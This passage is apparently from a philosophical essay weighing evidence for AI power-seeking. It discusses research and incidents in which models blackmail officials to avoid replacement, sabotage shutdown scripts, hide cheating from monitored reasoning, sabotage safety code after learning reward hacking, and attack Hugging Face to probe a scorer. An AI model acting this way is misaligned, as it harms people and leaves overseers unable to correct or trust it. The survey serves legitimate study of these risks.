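This would be a more direct route from misalignment to power-seeking than Dung's cases offer. But the agent came to value keys because it repeatedly collected them in training and was then rewarded. By the same mechanism, an agent would learn to value power over people only if it repeatedly gained such power in training and was then rewarded. That might happen to a system trained to run simulated businesses or win simulated wars, but probably not to one trained to fix bugs.

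### Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o

Thorstad accepts that rewards and goals will sometimes go wrong and that developers won't always notice. He objects that the known errors are mild and that many involve very simple systems. An argument for catastrophe requires misalignment at least as severe as catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping, and he thinks no example of goal misgeneralization is nearly that severe.

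Thorstad takes up a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given every living person tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad replies that this would be a serious danger if developers had to write goals into a machine as crude formulas, but that we can't assume a superintelligence would understand instructions so poorly. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it said no and explained that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. It also rejected the idea of hoarding keys and ignoring chests.

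This is a good reply to Russell's scenario, which depends on a system taking its instructions in an absurdly literal way, but it is weaker against examples involving language models. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention that InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. That error was mild, but it can't have come from misunderstanding the question.

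A larger problem is that Thorstad's conversation shows only what GPT-4o would say. A system that had merely learned which answers users approve of would refuse to infect people, just as a system that cared about them would. Thorstad himself makes a similar point about hidden goals, noting that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would hardly tell us.

### Telling a machine what to do in English

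Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini develop the idea that language models understand us into a fuller argument. They discuss language agents, programs that repeatedly call on a language model to observe, plan and act. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each inhabitant had a written backstory and record of its memories, which the language model used to plan its day. One of them, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day campaigning.

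The developer of such an agent can state its goal in a sentence. An agent told to try to win a boat race has no reason to go in circles hitting targets, and one told to open chests, and that keys are useful for opening them, collects only as many keys as it needs. The agent's plans are also in English, so people can read them, and a less capable AI could check them for signs of power-seeking.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how this might change Carlsmith's estimates. They suppose that humanity has developed artificial general intelligence, and they make each claim below conditional on the ones above it. Unlike Dung, they define alignment in terms of power-seeking, calling a system fully aligned if its probability of seeking power is acceptably low.

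| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This leads to humanity's permanent disempowerment | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

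Most of the reduction comes from the first and third claims. If Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had left the second at 0.65, their other changes would still have brought the total down to about 0.1%. So they mainly argue that safe systems will be easier to build and dangerous ones easier to stop. They only moderately lower the probability that systems will seek power if safe ones turn out to be hard to build.

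They consider the worry that the language model inside the agent might have goals of its own. If it were asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, for example, it might write a plan that secretly served another purpose. They reply that nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, that it doesn't know how the agent works, and that it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could find it.

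This was a reasonable description of the agents of 2023, which developers built around models trained for other purposes. It fits later agents less well, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on the kind of work agents do. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in this kind of training had become very responsive to what it believed its grader wanted. A model like this may receive its instructions in English, but a reward function has also shaped how it carries them out, so reward misspecification is a problem again.

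A model's written reasoning has also turned out to be a less reliable guide to its intentions than researchers hoped. Transformer describes an OpenAI study in which researchers penalised o3-mini whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Easily directed agents could also be dangerous because they would obey criminals. Yum, a critic, argues that making AI easier to align may therefore do more harm than good. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but points out that he and Goldstein made a claim only about catastrophes in which humans lose control.

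### Knowing what is right and caring about it

The argument from understanding also assumes that a system which knows what people value will tend to act on those values. Philosophers had debated a similar issue before ChatGPT appeared. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, objected to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that an AI needs general intelligence like ours, not just skill at finding means to a given goal, to escape human control.

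Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. To threaten anyone, it has to think beyond the board and realise, for example, that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They can find no principled reason why it would realise this but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could have both kinds of thought. If "important" means important for winning at Go, then it is false that other things are more important. If it means important by some other standard, the program can agree and carry on, because it doesn't care about that standard. A paperclip maximiser would likewise judge any new goal by its present one, as the stamp collector did. It would switch only in odd circumstances, such as when a more powerful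 AI threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused and promised it a mountain of them if it agreed.

Häggström admits that this argument is slightly circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of this kind. The argument also applies best to a system with a single goal. If a system's motives are messy, reflection could change how it resolves conflicts between them.

Dung puts the distinction more simply in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence could therefore write the best ethics papers in the world and have no interest in acting on them. Müller and Cannon had considered this possibility and answered that it is a separate assumption that needs its own defence, and that anyone who makes it no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

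One might hope to rule out a superintelligence that is indifferent to morality by appealing to moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If internalism is true and there are moral truths that a superintelligence would know, then it seems the superintelligence would have to be motivated by them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism.

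Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An internalist can accept that a machine could say killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and deny only that the machine sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Dung points out that the victims would be harmed either way.

Dung is right that moral understanding doesn't guarantee moral motivation, but the power-seeking step is a prediction, so it also matters how often the two go together. Peter Railton suspects that they develop together. He cites evidence about psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. Dung's main counterevidence is that reinforcement learning can make a system extremely good at earning almost any kind of reward, including a meaningless game score. Dung leaves open whether this holds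 for the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more generally that intelligence and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about animals, but developers don't produce AI systems by natural selection. Even if they did, the values that help an organism survive needn't include concern for anyone else. An AI that valued its own survival above all would be more likely to seek power than one without that value.

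### Small faults that spread

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when training goes slightly wrong, using GPT-4o, the model that Thorstad questioned. They trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. They then asked it open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

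On eight such questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humans. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time. Another version was trained on the same insecure code, but with users saying they needed it for a computer security class. That version showed almost no misalignment, so the insecure code can't have caused the change by itself, and it mattered whether the assistant was deceiving anyone.

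Betley and colleagues chose the bad examples themselves, but a similar effect can begin with a poorly specified reward. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), working mostly at the AI company Anthropic, describe a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks where those methods worked, taken from Anthropic's own training. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to do worse on misalignment tests that its training hadn't covered. When the researchers had it work on the code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

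Ordinary training with human feedback made this model behave well in conversation but left much of the misalignment in place when it worked as an agent, which is a problem for anyone who relies on conversations like Thorstad's. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

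Moral understanding doesn't seem to have protected these models, and it may have helped the misalignment spread. A system that recognises deception as wrong might learn from its training that it is the sort of assistant that does wrong, and then behave that way in other situations. This would explain why the security class and the permission to cheat made such a difference, since both changed what the behaviour meant but left the behaviour itself much the same.

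So Thorstad can no longer dismiss the evidence as mild errors in simple systems. A language model can learn a narrow fault from a badly chosen reward and end up trying to undermine AI safety research. But the two experiments don't show the severe misalignment he asks for. The models misbehaved only some of the time, and the researchers had set up conditions in which they expected trouble. Susceptibility may also vary a lot between models, since gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 responded very differently to similar training in cheating. And a model that says AI should rule over humans in one answer out of many may have no lasting goal that ruling would serve. To meet Thorstad's demand, researchers would need to find a capable model that consistently sacrifices human control to pursue another goal, including when it believes the consequences are real.

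## Observed behaviour that resembles power-seeking

A model that sabotages safety research is misaligned, but it hasn't necessarily tried to gain power. The most direct evidence for the power-seeking step would come from systems that acquire resources, resist shutdown or get around human control because doing so helps them achieve some other goal.

In their 2024 survey, Bales and colleagues cite three sources on whether existing systems behave in ways that resemble power-seeking. In 2020, Bowen Baker and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. They rewarded the agents only for hiding or for finding the hiders, but the hiders also learned to lock ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to say that they wanted to acquire resources and preserve their goals. The third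 source is the system card, a kind of safety report, that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. In early tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at gaining resources and copying itself without human help.

These sources are now mostly of historical interest. The hide-and-seek agents show on a small scale how control over objects can become useful to an agent even when nobody rewards it for that control, but they had no information about people. A model can also produce text about wanting resources without ever trying to get any. In the best-known story from the GPT-4 system card, the model pretended to be blind to get a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, because it couldn't do so itself.

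*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking and suggests that systems weren't yet sophisticated enough for it. There are better candidates among later systems. According to Transformer, OpenAI's model o1 gained access during a test to tools it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI said this reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence".

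### Four questions about any such case

How alarming a case looks is a poor guide to whether it supports the power-seeking step. Each of the four questions below relies on a distinction the philosophers draw, though none of the philosophers has proposed the questions as a test.

1. Was the behaviour a means to another goal? The instrumental convergence thesis is about what helps an agent with something else. It gets no support from a system that resists shutdown because someone told it to, or because it is imitating a robot in a film.
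2. Does the behaviour appear across different goals? The thesis covers a wide range of them, so one goal that favours power is weak evidence.
3. Does it persist outside one task? An agent that has a use for power only until it has fixed a bug is much less dangerous than one with plans for the next ten years.
4. Is its scale anywhere near disempowerment? Thorstad distinguishes what would be useful to agents, what they would pursue, and what they would pursue far enough to disempower humanity.

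A case in which the answer to the first two questions is yes supports Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue things such as power, but the argument for catastrophe requires more than that claim. An experiment that produced a full yes to the fourth question would itself be a catastrophe, but researchers could still find out whether a system will knowingly sacrifice something very important to people for a small gain.

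### Blackmail at an invented company

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for its Claude 4 models, which describes a test of Claude Opus 4. Researchers gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for this was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

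A follow-up study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, tested 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal at a fictional company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. They then either threatened to replace the model with an updated version or had the company change direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal. Some models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. They often did so even when the researchers had directly told them not to.

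*The Law of Stop* (2026), a law paper about controlling AI agents, gives some of the blackmail rates:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme variant, the executive who planned to replace the model was dying in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. According to a legal commentary from LawAI, DeepSeek-R1 let him die 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement. Anthropic's researchers called this variant "extremely contrived".

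The blackmail looks like a means to an end. LawAI argues that it is best understood through the threat of replacement and the incentives this creates, whether or not the models have "true" intentions. This is close to the undemanding notion of a goal that Dung borrows from Dennett. But it isn't always clear which end the blackmail served. If a replacement would pursue the same business goal just as well, that goal gives the model no reason to resist. A model that resists anyway may value its own survival for its own sake, or may be acting out a familiar kind of story.

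The models misbehaved both when threatened with replacement and when their goals conflicted with the company's, so the results cover more than one situation. However, all the goals came from similar stories that the researchers wrote, and the study didn't show that any model kept its goal after the story ended. The harm was also limited to particular people and a single company, so the answer to the fourth question is clearly no.

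Critics have focused on how artificial the scenarios were. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers themselves said the blackmail scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* collects reactions to the study, including an informal test by Wyatt Walls, which suggested that the self-preserving behaviour depended on one line in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work). That line mentioned the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals, a fairly strong cue for self-preservation.

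One reply is that plenty of real prompts will contain careless lines like this. I think that is right, so the study can show what some models will do in certain situations, but not how often they would do it. A blackmail rate of 96% in a story with only one way out does not estimate how often office assistants will blackmail people. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to a passage that *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces.

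The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to judge this before acting, and it misbehaved more when it classified the situation as real. This weakens the explanation that Claude resorted to blackmail only because it recognised that nobody could get hurt, although its stated judgement may not drive its behaviour.

### Maths problems and a shutdown script

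Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, describes the first shutdown experiments, which Palisade Research ran on models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Each model had to solve some basic maths problems. After the third, the model got a warning that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, all the Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied, but some OpenAI models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism.

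Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues later ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering questions after it should have shut down. Thorstad (2026) gives the most useful philosophical discussion of their results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time when nobody had told them to allow the shutdown.

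He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the shutdown | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| Give this priority over literally any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

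(Thorstad gives only Grok 4's figures for the last two rows.)

Palisade tried increasingly firm instructions in its 2025 experiments. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance, though OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising, since the system prompt might be expected to carry more authority. *The Law of Stop* takes this result to show that even a very firm instruction is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

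To find out why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, researchers at Google DeepMind examined the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they conclude that the model was making a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. It stopped resisting when they made clear that complying with the shutdown came first.

According to Thorstad, the resistance to shutdown also disappeared in three leading models when the team explained that they were being shut down so that they could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A system that cared about its own survival should have had more reason to resist after hearing this. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that these models had no general desire to survive, or at least none strong enough to outweigh a clear request.

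But the behaviour may still have something to do with instrumental convergence. Bostrom expected agents to care about survival only as a means to their goals, and a model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems fits this description fairly well. A commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggests that the models see that avoiding shutdown is useful but don't consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction.

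Another participant replies by distinguishing narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whenever it has the choice, although instructions might still override this. The participant thinks the experiment supports only the narrow kind.

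That conclusion seems right. On the first question, this case is stronger than the blackmail study, because the goal of finishing the task explains the resistance without appeal to replacement or revenge. It is weaker on the second, because the models all had the same sort of goal and nothing suggests that the resistance would last beyond the task. The scale was also small, since the models could gain only a few more maths problems by resisting.

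### Thorstad on the empirical argument

Thorstad discusses these experiments because some people infer from them that future AI will be hard to shut down when it matters most. He sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Unless people intervene substantially, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. Unless people intervene substantially, some leading future systems will probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

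He expects critics to accept the first two claims and reject the inference to the third. The maths problems were a single task in a single study and involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe. Most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4, and he thinks the results for the other twelve might count against widespread resistance. The DeepMind team's clarifications stopped the behaviour in the models it tested.

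The most important difference between these cases and a catastrophe is the harm involved. A model that shuts down partway through its maths problems leaves them unfinished and gains nothing unless it also wants to obey. In a catastrophe, any concern for people's welfare or preferences would give the model a strong reason to shut down. Thorstad argues that an existential catastrophe would also be very bad for many final goals, so one can't simply assume that a model that resists shutdown during maths problems would also resist it in a catastrophe.

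His point about Grok 4 is less persuasive as an argument about the power-seeking step. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some systems be dangerous, so one model out of thirteen could matter a great deal if it were powerful enough. The other twelve would be reassuring mainly if developers could identify the exception and decided not to deploy it.

### Apes, trainers and AI researchers

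Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that much of the research on AI "scheming" (the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals) has the same weaknesses as older research on whether apes could learn language.

In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers thought they were close to talking with apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar success with his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every interaction and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing, and that one of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

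Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies heavily on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in language that attributes too much to the models. They don't apply every criticism to every study, and they say that scheming may well be possible.

Critics of the shutdown experiments describe a control that the experiments lack. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between them, nobody would call it a threat to humanity. The critics argue that a model wavering between finishing its problems and shutting down may be doing much the same thing in a more frightening scenario.

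The comparison explains some of the behaviour, but not all of it. A model that picks the wrong dessert only chooses between two answers, whereas some models in the shutdown experiments overwrote the shutdown command, which takes some planning. In the later experiments, the researchers also varied the instructions and measured how often each model resisted, which is the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

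Tests of models playing chess also show how a result can depend on what researchers count. Against a much stronger program, o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacking, because they thought the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might just have been playing badly.

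Some philosophers compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without wanting to hurt anyone. We can't infer from the performance what the actor will do after the play. This is a good reason to doubt that a model which blackmails someone in a test has a lasting desire to blackmail people. The comparison is less reassuring about AI agents that can send real emails, because a threat can harm its recipient even if the model is only playing a part.

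### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The researchers had not invented a scenario to tempt the agents.

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining, and these were some of the commonest:

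| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in the hope of finding something | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mostly to understand how the automated scorer decided whether an agent had passed, and less to steal answers. Around 60% of the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, while roughly 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts.

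The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. The agents had found a way to cheat, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers and fail them. OpenAI hadn't included such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

This is good evidence that a capable system will seek access and resources as a means to other ends. Nobody had asked the agents to get into Hugging Face's systems, and the access was useful to them only for what they hoped to do with it. Some had no definite plan for using it, and METR found that many joined in hoping to find something interesting to share. This resembles the preference for more options that Gallow and Tarsney find in their models, although an agent's willingness to explore could have other explanations.

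Unclear instructions are also a much weaker explanation here than in the shutdown experiments. The agents' instructions permitted only one kind of solution and said they would fail if they used another. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

There is a reasonable case for treating the incident as support for Goal Pursuit, because the agents' behaviour was closer to Thorstad's bank robbery than to collecting a salary. Their concern for rules and other people's property was evidently too weak to stop them, even though they stood to gain only a better test result.

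The support is still limited, because Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of agents. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Their tasks differed but all came from the same test, which nearly all the agents aimed to pass. The test also required them to break into software, so attacking a company was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent that books flights.

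### Short of catastrophic pursuit

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require the agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that these agents aimed at anything like that. An agent whose goal is to pass a test can use information about the scorer, but it has no obvious use for control over governments or the world's food supply. It would achieve its goal if it could pass by cheating quietly.

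The agents' attitude to people supports the same conclusion. They often thought about how to get past automated checks, but when METR searched for reasoning about hiding from humans, it found only rare, weak examples. The agents also showed a little restraint. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, because it thought the email would probably be unwanted or manipulative. METR reports, however, that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

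The attack shows that these agents placed little weight on avoiding harm to a company, but not how much weight they would place on avoiding the far greater harm of disempowering humanity. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour.

The agents' treatment of each other is also hard to explain with a simple account of instrumental convergence. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information that would help others. This would usually be irrational for an agent whose only final goal was its own task. Some thought they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little to lose. Others reasoned that helping was altruistic. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in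 certain cases, which might explain this behaviour.

Other models may have a similar tendency. Fortune (2026) reports on research at the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this from human writing, or that they have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, a model might resist another system's shutdown even when this didn't serve its own goals. That could be dangerous, but it wouldn't be instrumental convergence.

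The project's persistence is a little more worrying. Some agents passed their notes to others as their runs neared an end, so the project continued for days after its first contributors had stopped. METR also mentions that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Agents therefore seem to have collaborated without permission outside this test too. There is no comparable evidence that any agent had a long-term goal behind this behaviour.

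These findings about motives call for some caution. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts and only six days at OpenAI, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading and didn't have time to check its classification of the 100 agents carefully. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. An agent's written reasoning can also be a poor guide to why it acts.

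One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, nevertheless calls the incident a major warning shot. A commenter suggests a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. This explanation is compatible with the warning, because trying very hard to complete a task is what would lead an agent to seek power instrumentally. Whether the agent stops at a message board or goes much further depends on the task and on what else the agent cares about.

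Thorstad's paper on shutdown appeared in June 2026, before the attack, and so does not assess it. By the paper's standards, the attack is stronger evidence than the maths problems, because it did real harm and the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. But it still came mostly from one model, and the situation was far from one in which continuing would cause an existential catastrophe.

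Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini ask instead which goals future systems will actually have, and the incident gives some indication of what training can produce. At least one highly capable model came out of training willing to go to great lengths to pass a test. If developers give later models longer and more open-ended tasks, the same persistence could make much more power worth seeking. Dung's fourth premise concerns systems that would succeed if they tried to disempower humanity, and neither the attack nor any of the experiments involved such a system.
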